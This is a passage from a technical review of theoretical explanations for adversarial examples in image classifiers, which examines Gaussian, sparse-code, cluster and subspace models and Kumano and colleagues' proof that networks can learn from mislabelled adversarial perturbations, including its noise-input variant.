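Goh looked for useful but fragile features in CIFAR-10's pictures of trucks and frogs, using the singular vectors of the data, which are directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. The fragile directions were also less useful. Besides the contaminated features, Goh built a useful but fragile feature by adding many of these directions together. If photographs do contain faint class patterns, the patterns are probably spread over many directions, unlike the single faint coordinate in the example.

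### Learning from data that look reversed

*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) shows that when the classes are Gaussian, a linear classifier can learn the right rule from adversarial training even if the attack makes every correctly labelled input seem to have the wrong label. In Hayes's model, the variance is the same in every coordinate and the positive class is centred at μ > 0. If the L∞ budget ε is larger than μ, the attack can move the positive class to μ − ε, below zero, and the negative class above zero.

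The classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, and its loss is −y(θ·x). The worst perturbation shifts each coordinate by the full ε, in the direction that depends on the sign of the current weight. With learning rate η, gradient descent changes a weight on average by

- η(μ − ε) when the weight is positive
- η(μ + ε) when the weight is negative

If ε is smaller than μ, both changes are positive and the weight keeps growing. If ε is larger, the weight falls when it is positive and rises when it is negative, so it keeps crossing zero. But the rises are bigger than the falls. For the two to balance over a long run, the weight has to be positive for a share p of the steps, where

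p(ε − μ) = (1 − p)(ε + μ), and so p = ½ + μ/(2ε).

In Hayes's example, μ = 1, ε = 1.5 and η = ½, so the weight either falls by 0.25 or rises by 1.25 at each step. Starting just above zero, it goes to about −0.25, then 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and back to its starting point. It is positive at five of every six steps, which matches the formula.

In one dimension, only the sign of the weight matters. With μ and the standard deviation both equal to 1, any positive weight classifies 84.13% of clean inputs correctly, which is the best possible result, and any negative weight 15.87%. Hayes measured 84.06% with a budget of 20. But at that budget the formula makes the weight positive only 52.5% of the time, so a good result depends on when training stops. Hayes's result holds for an arbitrarily strong attack only in the sense that success remains more likely than failure.

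Hayes also ran the experiment in 100 dimensions. With budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4 times μ, test accuracy reached 100% after about ten epochs. With a budget of 10μ, accuracy averaged between 80% and 90% for two loss functions and swung between 0% and 100% for the third. Hayes's claim that any positive weights are optimal holds exactly only in one dimension. With two coordinates centred at ±1 and standard deviations of 1, equal weights give 92.1% accuracy, while weights of 1 and 0.01 give 84.4%.

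A classifier can learn the right rule from reversed data because the data model is so simple. All the class information lies along one direction, and the symmetry of the classes puts the boundary at zero. Even if every label were reversed, a classifier could learn that direction from the data, leaving only the sign to find. Adversarial training finds the sign because the attack reverses direction whenever the weight changes sign. The attack's effects on the weight therefore largely cancel over time, while the data's contribution of μ always has the same sign. The symmetry is also necessary. Hayes notes that if both class centres are positive, a classifier trained with the linear loss can't learn where to put the boundary.

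The same simplicity would make a one-dimensional theorem about perturbation learning uninformative. With shifted targets and unlimited data, the second classifier would have the best possible accuracy if ε were larger than μ and the worst possible if ε were smaller. Intermediate accuracies, such as the 43.7% on CIFAR-10, could not occur.

Hayes then adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with L∞ budgets of 32/255, 127/255 and 255/255. With the two larger budgets, test accuracy never rose above the 10% expected from guessing. Hayes concludes that results about simple Gaussian data may not carry over to realistic problems.

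That warning is justified, but the two settings differ in more than their data. The Gaussian attack moves all inputs of a class by the same amount, which preserves the differences between them. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 127/255 is enough to turn any photograph almost uniformly grey, so the attack could remove most of the information the network needs. The experiment shows that the theorem doesn't transfer, but not which of its assumptions is responsible.

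### Sparse codes

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) spreads the class information over many directions. Each input is a sum of about k patterns from a dictionary of d orthogonal patterns, plus noise, where k is smaller than √d. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the amounts of each pattern. The weights are all of similar size, so every pattern matters to the label, though each input contains only a few.

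They trained a two-layer ReLU network, whose hidden units, or neurons, output zero whenever their input is negative. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, after ordinary training, many neurons have weights of roughly this form:

one dictionary pattern + (k/d) × the label-weighted sum of all the others.

They call the second part a dense mixture. With d = 10,000 and k = 27, each pattern in the mixture has a weight of about 0.003, ignoring constants. A clean input contains only about 27 patterns, so the mixture barely responds to it. A perturbation can add a little of all 10,000, and the mixture then responds about √d = 100 times more strongly per unit of input length.

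The mixture builds up because each step of gradient descent adds a little of any direction that correlates with the label. Clean inputs hardly activate the mixture, so ordinary training leaves it in place. Adversarial training removes it, and Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this makes the network robust while changing only a vanishing fraction of the weights.

The perturbation that fools the first network points along the label-weighted sum of all the patterns, which is the rule that generates the labels. This direction is the same for every network trained on the data, so the perturbation transfers between them. Without noise, the direction classifies clean inputs perfectly, and a second classifier that learned it would succeed. But the theorem also allows noise much stronger than the signal, and then no linear rule classifies clean inputs well. The first network is vulnerable in both cases,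 so its vulnerability is little evidence of how much a second classifier could learn.

Allen-Zhu and Li believe their result requires both the training method and the sparse structure. They point out that for well-conditioned Gaussian mixtures with a linear label rule, ordinary training already gives the most robust classifier. As evidence that the model suits images, they rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures from the first-layer features of an adversarially trained network, using an average of at most 4.05% of the features. This supports the sparsity assumption but doesn't test the assumption that puts class information into the perturbation, which is that the label is a weighted sum of all the patterns.

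### Clusters

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, modelled the inputs as k clusters, each with Gaussian scatter around a centre μⱼ of length √d. All inputs in a cluster share one label yⱼ, but a class may contain many clusters, as "dog" covers many breeds. The centres are nearly orthogonal, with inner products no larger than about d/(10k).

Frei and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that once the training loss is low enough, the weights approach a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for having the smallest weights that still give every training input an output of at least 1 on the correct side. There, each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. Frei and colleagues prove that every cluster contributes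 to these sums to a similar degree. The network therefore recognises new inputs from all the clusters, but it is also sensitive to changes along all k centres at once.

An attack can exploit this by moving an input along the label-weighted sum of the centres,

u = y₁μ₁ + y₂μ₂ + … + yₖμₖ.

If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a step of order √(d/k) along this line changes how the network classifies almost every input. The direction is the same for all networks that gradient flow could produce and, apart from its sign, for all inputs.

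For example, with d = 10,000 and 25 exactly orthogonal clusters that have very little scatter, each centre has length 100 and any two are 141 apart. A linear classifier with weights u outputs ±10,000 at a centre. The length of u is 500, so a step of 10,000/500 = 20 reaches the boundary. This step changes the input's component along each centre by only 4, while its component along its own centre starts at 100. The perturbed input still clearly belongs to its original cluster, but it now has a small positive component along every centre in the other class.

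Frei and colleagues construct a much more robust network for the same data, with one neuron per cluster that is active only near that cluster's centre. In the example, an attack must move an input a distance of 50 from a centre to change this network's answer. Gradient flow doesn't produce this network, so the distribution alone doesn't explain the vulnerability.

The distribution accounts for the class information in the perturbation. For an input x in cluster r, every term of u·x is small except yᵣμᵣ·x, which is close to yᵣ × d, because the centres are nearly orthogonal. The sign of u·x is therefore almost always the correct label, as Frei and colleagues prove in a lemma that doesn't involve neural networks. A second classifier that learned only u would classify clean inputs almost perfectly. The data model guarantees that u is a useful feature, and the analysis of training shows that the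 first network is sensitive to it.

A second classifier might not learn u. With shifted targets, every input in a cluster has the same wrong label, and the cluster's own component is 25 times larger than the trace of any other, so a network could fit the training set by learning the wrong label for each cluster. Frei and colleagues do not analyse this case.

Changes to the network or the labels can also alter the direction of the perturbation. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) keeps similar clusters but replaces the ReLU with a polynomial ReLU. The neurons then tend to learn individual cluster centres, and the network withstands much larger attacks. In *Feature Averaging* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent with small initial weights makes each neuron learn an average of its class's cluster centres. When they trained a network to predict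 the cluster instead of the class, the neurons learned separate centres and the network became robust.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect on real images. They merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five and compared how robustly two networks told the groups apart. The network trained with all ten labels was more robust than the one trained with only the two group labels. This suggests that averaging also occurs outside the cluster model, though it doesn't show that real images form nearly orthogonal clusters.

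### Low-dimensional subspaces

The perturbations described in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) contain no class patterns, whereas those in the cluster model are made of them. The paper assumes that all the data lie exactly on a flat subspace, such as a plane in three-dimensional space, so that ℓ of the d total dimensions are perpendicular to the data. The proof places no other condition on how the classes are arranged.

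Suppose the data lie in the plane where the third coordinate is zero, and a neuron starts with a random weight of 0.7 on that coordinate. Gradient descent changes the neuron's weights by adding multiples of the training inputs, which are all zero in that coordinate, so the weight stays at 0.7. The weight has no effect on clean inputs, but it lets an attack change the network's output by changing the third coordinate.

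In higher dimensions, an attack can combine many such leftover weights. Melamed and colleagues train the first layer and keep the second fixed, so each neuron either always raises the output or always lowers it. To lower the output, the attack sums the parts of the neurons' initial weights that are perpendicular to the data, with a plus sign for neurons that lower the output and a minus sign for those that raise it.

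The sum works because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. With m neurons, each one's inner product with its own part of the sum is about ℓ/d, while its inner product with the rest is only about √(ℓm)/d. When ℓ is much larger than m, the perturbation strengthens the active neurons that push down and does not strengthen any that push up. Melamed and colleagues prove that it changes the network's answer and that its length is at most

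8√2 × N(x) × (m/a) × √(d/ℓ),

where N(x) is the size of the output at the clean input x, and a is the number of active neurons that push the desired way. The more dimensions the data leave unused, the smaller this bound is.

A second classifier couldn't learn to classify clean inputs from this kind of perturbation. It might learn to predict the target label from the new direction, even perfectly on the training set, but clean inputs of either class have no component in that direction. The perturbation also depends on the first network's random initial weights, so there is no reason to expect it to fool another network. An attack on these data could therefore succeed even though the feature hypothesis was false for its perturbations.

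The theorem doesn't imply that all attacks behave this way. PGD can also move an input within the subspace, which may add class patterns to it. A perturbation with components both inside and outside the subspace could fool the first network largely through leftover weights and still contain something a second network can learn from.

Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of changing the initial weights, using MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. When they made the first layer's initial weights smaller, attacks perpendicular to the data's subspace had to be larger to succeed, while attacks within it were hardly affected. This is good evidence for their explanation when the data lie on a subspace.

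Ordinary photographs lie only approximately in a low-dimensional subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions contain 95% of the variance, but the remaining 5% can still change the weights in the other dimensions during training. The theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d). Even if the 216 dimensions contained all the variance, this condition would limit the network to eight neurons (using natural logarithms). Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a technical limitation of their proof.

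In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object that the effect depends on stopping training early. With enough training, the learned weights grow until the leftover weights are negligible by comparison. In their model, each cluster has its own small random shift that extends into all dimensions, so the weights perpendicular to the main subspace come from the training data, as a label-weighted sum of these shifts plus noise.

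Haldar and colleagues treat these weights as unrelated to the underlying signal. But new inputs from a cluster have the same shift as the training inputs, so the shift helps to predict the label. It can therefore be a useful feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, and a second classifier could learn from perturbations made from it, so a small change to the assumption about the data is enough to reverse the answer.

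Directions in which the data vary little may be necessary for classification. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) gives the example of telling birds from insects. Wing size varies widely and separates most of them, but some insects have larger wings than the smallest hummingbirds. The presence of a beak, which the paper treats as a low-variance feature, distinguishes the birds from the insects in those cases.

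### How the models compare

| Model | Where the perturbation points | Use on clean inputs | What the distribution supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians (Ilyas and colleagues) | Along Σ⁻¹μ, for an attack on the decision | High | A difference between class averages |
| Equal-scatter Gaussians (Hayes) | Against the true label under the current weights | High once the sign is right | One informative direction and a boundary at zero |
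| Sparse code (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Along the label-weighted sum of all patterns | High without noise, low with strong noise | A label rule that involves every pattern |
| Clusters (Frei and colleagues) | Along the label-weighted sum of centres | Almost perfect | Nearly orthogonal centres with one label each |
| Subspace (Melamed and colleagues) | Along leftover initial weights, off the subspace | None | Directions in which no clean input varies |

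Simulations can't show which of these models fits real data, because theorists usually generate the simulated data from the model they are testing. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), for example, still checks its analysis on Gaussian data built to match its assumptions. Such a check can reveal a mistake in the mathematics, but it can't show that photographs have the assumed structure.

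The behaviour of real networks is more informative. Perturbations often fool networks that started from different weights, and classifiers trained on the perturbations recognise clean pictures. Both facts fit the cluster model better than the idea that perturbations come entirely from leftover initial weights. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that the directions in which images vary most contribute very little to adversarial perturbations. This would be expected if the perturbations used faint class patterns, but also if they used directions in which the data barely vary. The paper leaves open whether the directions they do use help to predict the class.

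## The first proof: training samples that are nearly orthogonal (2022–2024)

A proof about perturbation learning has to describe two trained networks, the standard classifier and the new one. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) derives a formula for the decision boundary of a small network trained on nearly orthogonal data. The paper is not about adversarial examples, but its formula can describe both networks. *Theoretical Explanation for Generalization from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2023) uses the formula to give the first proof that a network can learn from perturbations with wrong labels. Kumano and colleagues published the full version in 2024.

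### A network with a straight boundary

The network sorts inputs into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It has one hidden layer of m neurons and no bias terms:

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + aₘφ(wₘ·x).

Training changes only the weight vectors wⱼ. Half of the aⱼ stay at +1/√m and the other half at −1/√m. The function φ is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope γ between 0 and 1. Training runs gradient flow on the exponential or logistic loss with no time limit.

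Let R_min and R_max be the lengths of the shortest and longest of the N training samples. Let p_max be the largest inner product between two different samples, ignoring its sign. Frei and colleagues prove that if

p_max ≤ γ³R_min⁴ / (3N·R_max²),

then the trained network gives every input z the sign of

f_bdy(z) = Σ λₙyₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩,

where each λₙ lies between 1/(2R_max²) and 3/(2γ²R_min²). In effect, the network compares z with every training sample and adds up the similarities, counting positive samples for and negative samples against. If all samples have the same length and γ = 0.5, no sample can count more than 12 times as much as another.

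As in the cluster model, training approaches a solution in which each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training samples. The λₙ set the weights, and every sample needs an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Given the upper limit on the λₙ, all the other samples together can contribute at most

N × p_max × 3/(2γ²R_min²) ≤ γ/2

to the output at any one sample. This is less than half of the output needed, so the sample has to supply the rest through its own λₙ. The network therefore can't ignore any sample.

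Frei and colleagues then show that all the neurons with positive aⱼ end up with the same weight vector v, and all those with negative aⱼ with the same vector u. The output is

f(z) = (√m/2) × [φ(v·z) − φ(u·z)].

A leaky ReLU is strictly increasing, so the output is positive exactly when v·z is larger than u·z, and the decision boundary is linear. Writing v and u as sums of training samples shows that v·z − u·z equals f_bdy up to a positive factor. This argument fails for an ordinary ReLU, which is constant for negative inputs, and Frei and colleagues suspect that the boundary may not be linear in that case.

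Researchers already knew that ReLU networks were vulnerable to perturbations along the sum of labelled samples, Σ yₙxₙ. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied N nearly orthogonal samples of length √d in d dimensions. They proved that adding or subtracting a single vector along this sum, with a length of order √(d/N), changes the network's answer for every training sample. The vector depends only on the data, so it works against any network of this type that gradient flow could produce. They also constructed a network for the same data that withstands perturbations of order √d.

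### Deriving the new boundary

Here q is the weighted sum Σ λₙyₙxₙ, so that f_bdy(z) = ⟨q, z⟩, and tₙ is the target label of sample n. Kumano and colleagues define the attack on this boundary instead of on the network's output. The derivation has five steps.

1. **Perturb each sample.** The shortest way towards the target side is along q, so the perturbed sample is

   xₙ′ = xₙ + ε tₙ q/‖q‖.

2. **Train the new network on the pairs (xₙ′, tₙ).** If the perturbed samples are still nearly orthogonal, the theorem applies again with new weights λₙ′. The new network gives z the sign of

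   Σ λₙ′tₙ⟨xₙ′, z⟩.

3. **Insert the formula for xₙ′.** The sum becomes

   Σ λₙ′tₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩ + Σ λₙ′tₙ × ε tₙ⟨q, z⟩/‖q‖.

4. **Use tₙ × tₙ = 1.** The target labels disappear from the second part, leaving

   Σ λₙ′tₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩ + (Σ λₙ′) × ε f_bdy(z)/‖q‖.

5. **Divide by Σ λₙ′,** which is positive and so doesn't affect the sign:

   Σ λₙ′tₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩ / Σ λₙ′ + ε f_bdy(z)/‖q‖.

The first term, the effect of learning from mislabelled images, is an average of the similarities between z and the original samples, with the target labels as signs. The second term, the effect of the perturbations, is ε times the distance from z to the standard classifier's boundary, with a sign for the side z is on. If the second term is larger, the two classifiers give z the same label.

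The result depends on step 4. Each target label enters the calculation twice, first when the attack chooses a direction and again when the new network trains on it. The two factors cancel whether the target is right or wrong, so all N perturbations push the new boundary the same way. The original content of each sample is multiplied by its target label only once, so wrong labels make it misleading.

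In this model, every perturbation is the same vector apart from its sign. PGD perturbations of photographs vary more because a deep network's gradient changes from picture to picture.

Kumano and colleagues derive similar boundaries for attacks on the network itself, for L∞ attacks, and for sparse attacks, which keep the largest entries of q and set the rest to zero. They describe the sparse attacks as perturbations of a few pixels, but in their argument they assume that the attack changes a fixed share of the input values, so the number of changed values must grow with the size of the image.

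### How large the perturbations can be

Step 2 limits the budget ε because the attack adds a multiple of the same vector to every sample, which makes the samples less orthogonal. Kumano and colleagues find that ε can be at most of order √(d/N) for samples with lengths of order √d.

The constants are easiest to see when the samples are exactly orthogonal and all have length √d. Each sample then lies at a distance of √(d/N) from the standard classifier's boundary. Let s be the budget as a fraction of this distance. After the attack, two samples can have an inner product as large as (2s + s²) × d/N, while the theorem allows about γ³d/(3N). The budget must therefore satisfy

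2s + s² ≤ γ³/3.

The right side is always less than 1/3, so s must be less than about 0.155. For γ = 0.5, the limit on s is about 0.02. Kumano and colleagues use looser estimates in their proof, and their published condition allows only about 0.0012 for γ = 0.5 and 0.0083 for the most favourable slope.

So in the orthogonal case, no permitted perturbation changes the standard classifier's answer. A positive sample pushed towards the negative class stays on the positive side of the boundary. The theorem is therefore about learning from attacks that fail. It is still relevant because Ilyas and colleagues also found some learning from random targets when they attacked a robust classifier. But the theorem doesn't cover their main experiment, which used attacks that usually succeed.

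### Random targets and shifted targets

With random targets, the mislabelled-image term is an average of N similarities with random signs. If every similarity has size c, their average is typically about c/√N. In the orthogonal case, the perturbation term is s times the average of yₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩, which contains the same similarities with the true labels as signs. If the true labels match the signs of the similarities for every sample, this term has size sc. It is then larger than the typical mislabelled-image term when

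s√N > 1.

For s = 0.02, this requires more than 2,500 samples. For the published limit of 0.0012, it requires about 700,000.

Kumano and colleagues prove a result for the limit in which N and d both grow without bound. For a given input z that meets their conditions, the new classifier agrees with the standard one with a probability of at least 99.99%. They exclude inputs that have both of the following properties:

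- z is strongly similar to at least one training sample, with an inner product of order d.
- The sizes of its inner products with all the other samples add up to no more than order d.

The simplest example is a training sample, z = x₁. If the samples are orthogonal, its similarity to every other sample is zero. The mislabelled-image term is then about t₁d/N and the perturbation term is s × y₁d/N. Since s is less than 1, the new classifier gives x₁ its target label, even if that label is wrong. The clean sample is almost identical to the perturbed one the classifier was trained on, so it gets the same label.

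An input can't be strongly similar to many orthogonal samples at once, because the squares of its cosines with them add up to at most 1. For instance, at most four samples can have a cosine of 0.5 or more with it. Kumano and colleagues expect the exceptions to be rare in practice, since test sets usually leave out near-copies of training pictures. That is reasonable for near-copies, but photographs also resemble one another in ways that the orthogonality condition rules out.

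The theorem doesn't cover shifted targets, which with two classes means that every label is reversed. Kumano and colleagues show that under their assumptions the two terms then grow at the same rate, and they conclude that learning is feasible. But equal growth rates don't determine which term is larger. With orthogonal samples of equal length and equally many in each class, reversing every label turns the new boundary into

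(s − 1) × the average of yₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩.

For any s below 1, the new classifier gives every input the opposite label from the standard classifier. The permitted budgets are all well below 1, so perturbation learning fails completely in this case.

The Gaussian model has a similar threshold, since shifted targets work there only if the attack can move an average input across the boundary. In the orthogonal case, a budget of s = 2 would reflect every sample across the boundary and leave all the inner products unchanged. Frei and colleagues' theorem would still apply, and the new classifier would match the standard one exactly. Kumano and colleagues' condition excludes this budget because the condition has to work for every choice of target labels.

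To account for shifted targets, Kumano and colleagues also assume that each sample consists of robust and non-robust features and that the standard classifier uses only the non-robust ones. The attack then changes only the non-robust features. The added assumption is close to the feature hypothesis itself, so a proof based on it gives little independent support for it. Orthogonality alone therefore doesn't explain the 43.7% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues obtained with shifted targets.

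### The assumptions in numbers

For CIFAR-10, N = 50,000 and d = 3,072. Suppose someone rescales the pictures so that each has squared length d, and trains a network with γ = 0.5. The theorem then requires

p_max ≤ 0.5³ × 3,072 / (3 × 50,000) ≈ 0.0026.

Two independent random vectors of this length typically have an inner product of about √3,072 ≈ 55, which is more than 20,000 times what the condition allows. The condition must also hold for the worst of about 1.25 billion pairs.

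| 50,000 vectors of squared length 3,072 | Largest inner product |
|---|---|
| Allowed by the theorem | 0.0026 |
| Best possible arrangement | at least 53.7 |
| Independent random vectors | about 340 |

The middle row shows that no dataset of this size can satisfy the condition. The table of all inner products between N vectors in d dimensions has rank at most d. This forces the squares of its entries to add up to at least N²d. The diagonal contributes Nd², so the squares of the other entries average at least

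d(N − d)/(N − 1) ≈ 2,883,

and the square root of this is 53.7. No rescaling or centring of the pictures can avoid this limit as long as they keep 3,072 numbers each.

More generally, under this condition each sample's squared length is larger than the sum of its overlaps with all the others. The samples must then be linearly independent, so there can't be more samples than dimensions. Even two CIFAR-10 classes have too many training pictures (10,000 in total) to satisfy the condition.

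Having fewer samples than dimensions isn't enough either, because Frei and colleagues show that for Gaussian data the number of dimensions has to grow roughly as the square of the number of samples. With γ = 0.5, 50,000 independent random vectors would need more than 50 trillion dimensions. Two ImageNet classes have about 2,600 training pictures, with 150,528 numbers each at the usual resolution, so the limit on inner products would be about 2.4, compared with about 388 for a typical pair of random vectors.

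A smaller slope makes the condition harder to satisfy, because the limit is proportional to γ³. At γ = 0.01, a common default for leaky ReLUs, the CIFAR-10 limit falls from 0.0026 to about 0.00000002.

The permitted budget is also small. For CIFAR-10, √(d/N) is about 0.25, while Kumano and colleagues give √d, about 55, as the usual order of magnitude in practice. The ratio is √50,000, or about 224, but it compares only growth rates and leaves out the constants. Brightness values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25. Rescaling the images to a standard deviation of 1 turns the budget of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used into about 2, which is only eight times √(d/N). The permitted fraction s would widen the gap again. With s = 0.02, the actual budget would be about 400 times the permitted one.

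Kumano and colleagues make several of these criticisms themselves in their later paper on wide networks. They say that real datasets rarely satisfy the orthogonality condition and call the budget "unrealistically small". They add that the proof assumes infinite training time, leaky ReLUs and no bias terms, and that the attack needs a formula for the boundary, which is available only in limited settings.

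Some of the theorem's conclusions might hold even when its assumptions don't. In experiments by Vardi and colleagues, their single perturbation still changed the labels of almost all examples when the dataset had many more examples than dimensions. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, Kou, Chen and Gu (2023) replaced gradient flow with ordinary gradient descent, which takes steps of finite size. They proved that a single direction still comes to dominate the weights of leaky ReLU networks trained on nearly orthogonal data.

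Evidence from photographs is less favourable. Frei and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons on CIFAR-10 and measured its stable rank, which indicates how many directions the neurons' weights effectively use. Under the theorem, it would be at most 2. With standard initial weights, it never fell below 74 in a million training steps, though it fell to 3.25 when the initial weights were 50 times smaller. So a network trained in the usual way may not have the simple structure behind the proof.

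### What orthogonality supplies

Each perturbation is a multiple of q, a sum over the whole training set. In general, such a sum can lose information. If two almost identical pictures have opposite labels, their contributions nearly cancel, and the perturbation contains almost no trace of either. Near-orthogonality prevents this. For a training sample xₖ,

⟨q, xₖ⟩ = λₖyₖ‖xₖ‖² + the overlaps with the other samples.

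When all the samples have the same length, the first part has a size of at least 1/2 and the overlaps add up to at most γ/2, so the sign of ⟨q, xₖ⟩ is always yₖ. Someone with one perturbation, its target label and the training pictures could therefore work out the true label of every picture.

Kumano and colleagues take this as support for the feature hypothesis. But q can store the labels of the training samples without containing patterns that help with new inputs. The samples are linearly independent, so a linear classifier can fit any labels. If the training labels were random, q would store them just as reliably, although there would be nothing to learn about the classes.

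### What the growth assumption supplies

The theorem for random targets needs a further assumption, which concerns the test input z. Kumano and colleagues compare two sums:

- **unsigned:** Σ λₙ|⟨xₙ, z⟩|
- **signed:** |Σ λₙyₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩|

They assume that, as N and d increase, the two grow at the same rate. The signed sum is the size of the standard classifier's score at z, so this means the score is a substantial share of its largest possible value.

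For example, suppose that z has similarities of size c with 10,000 equally weighted samples. The unsigned sum is then proportional to 10,000c. If 60% of the samples favour one class and 40% the other, the signed sum is proportional to 2,000c, and the assumption holds as long as this split persists for larger N. If each sample is instead equally likely to favour either class, independently of the others, the signed sum is typically about 100c, and its share of the unsigned sum shrinks towards zero as N grows.

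The growth assumption largely determines which of the two terms is larger. Both contain the same similarities, but the mislabelled-image term uses random target labels as signs, while the perturbation term uses the true training labels. Random signs make the first sum behave like a sum of coin tosses, and the growth assumption rules this out for the second. Without the assumption, the perturbation term could be just as small as the mislabelled-image term, and the factor s would then make it smaller still. Kumano and colleagues remove the growth assumption only when they use random noise as base inputs.

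An example from Frei and colleagues shows that nearly orthogonal data can violate it. The positive class has clusters around μ₁ and −μ₁, and the negative class has clusters around μ₂ and −μ₂. With enough dimensions, the samples satisfy the orthogonality condition. But the network's boundary is linear, and any linear boundary has a test error of 50% on these data. For a new input near μ₁, the samples near μ₁ and those near −μ₁ contribute to the score with opposite signs. The signed sum is therefore usually much smaller than the unsigned one, so the theorem doesn't apply.

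Frei and colleagues also give an example in which a linear boundary works well. The two classes are Gaussian, with centres μ and −μ and a variance of 1 in every coordinate. If ‖μ‖² = √d and d is much larger than N², the data satisfy both the orthogonality condition and the growth assumption. For a new input, each training sample's contribution favours the correct class with a probability of about 84%, and the signed sum of the contributions is about 86% of the unsigned sum. With 100 training samples, the standard classifier is almost always right.

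The two-term formula then gives the accuracy of a new classifier trained on random targets. The typical size of the mislabelled-image term is √(2d/N), and that of the perturbation term is about s√d. With s = 0.02, the results are as follows.

| Training samples | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 92% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

So the theorem's assumptions can all hold at once, and when they do, perturbation learning works. But the third row already requires more than a trillion dimensions, and its accuracy would be only 53% with the published budget limit.

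The useful information in this example comes from the centre μ, a faint pattern shared by all the samples of a class. It accounts for about 1/√d of a sample's squared length. Orthogonality requires the pattern to be faint, because two samples from the same class overlap by about ‖μ‖². The growth assumption requires it to be strong enough to stand out from the random overlaps. The perturbation transmits the pattern to the new classifier, but the pattern itself comes from the data model.

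### Agreement with the standard classifier

The theorem of Kumano and colleagues establishes prediction agreement by comparing the signs of two scores at z. It does not involve the true class of z, so the standard classifier's accuracy on new inputs needs a separate argument. In the Gaussian example, the argument is that new inputs have the same centres as the training samples.

Suppose someone swapped the two labels throughout the original Gaussian training set before training the standard classifier. The inner products, the permitted budget and the sizes of both sums would stay the same, so the theorem would still apply. The standard classifier would be wrong on almost every new input, and with enough samples the new classifier would make the same mistakes.

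## Replacing natural images with random noise (2024)

The noise test adds adversarial perturbations to random noise instead of photographs and trains the second classifier on the result. The standard classifier is still trained on ordinary data with correct labels, but the second classifier is given natural images only when it is tested. Kumano and colleagues' 2024 paper on nearly orthogonal data includes both an experiment using this test and a second version of their theorem that covers it.

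They give two reasons for using noise. Noise has no visible content, such as a horse behind a frog, that might happen to match the target label. It also lets them drop the growth assumption that their proof for natural images needed.

The standard classifier learns from N samples with d numbers each. For the second training set, Kumano and colleagues generate N_adv noise vectors, drawing each of the d numbers independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. They assign each vector a target label of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Any number of noise vectors can be generated, so N_adv can be larger or smaller than N.

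### The boundary learned from noise

The derivation follows the one for natural samples, with the noise vector Xₙ in place of the sample xₙ. The attack adds ε tₙ q/‖q‖ to each vector, where tₙ is the target label and q is the weighted sum of labelled training samples that defines the standard classifier's boundary. If the perturbed noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, the new classifier gives an input z the sign of

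Σ λₙ′tₙ⟨Xₙ, z⟩ / Σ λₙ′ + ε f_bdy(z)/‖q‖.

The first term comes from the noise and the second from the perturbations. The target labels cancel in the second term, as before.

This derivation works for any vector q. For example, if a researcher added a faint drawing of a teapot to the noise vectors labelled +1 and subtracted it from those labelled −1, the new classifier would learn to sort inputs by their similarity to the teapot. Kumano and colleagues note that this step doesn't require the natural training samples to be nearly orthogonal. They need that condition to show that q describes the standard classifier's boundary, so the noise test still relies on an assumption about the first training set, even though the second contains no natural images.

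The noise vectors must meet the same condition. Each has a squared length of about d/3, so the theorem allows any two to overlap by at most about γ³d/(9N_adv), where γ is the slope of the leaky ReLU. A typical pair overlaps by √d/3, so it meets the condition only if d is at least 9N_adv²/γ⁶, which is 576 N_adv² for γ = 0.5. For every pair to meet it, d must be larger still. Kumano and colleagues summarise this as d > N_adv², leaving out the constants.

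Noise allows a larger perturbation budget. Each natural training sample lies on the correct side of the standard classifier's boundary, and the attack adds to the overlaps that this creates. Noise vectors lie on either side at random, typically within about 0.6 of the boundary, so the attack adds little to their overlaps except ε². For γ = 0.5 and very large d, the budget can be about 0.12 × √(d/N_adv) with noise, but could be only about 0.02 × √(d/N) with orthogonal natural samples of length √d.

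This also means the attacks succeed. The perturbation budget grows with d while a noise vector's typical distance from the boundary stays at about 0.6, so in high dimensions almost every perturbed vector ends up on the target side of the boundary. The theorem for natural samples covered only attacks too weak to change the standard classifier's prediction in the orthogonal case.

### Comparing the two terms

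For the new classifier to agree with the standard one at z, the perturbation term has to be larger than the noise term. Kumano and colleagues assume that z has length of order √d and that its score f_bdy(z) doesn't shrink towards zero as the data grow. With the largest permitted budget, and leaving out logarithms, their rates are

- **noise term:** at most of order √d / N_adv
- **perturbation term:** at least of order d / √(N_adv × N)

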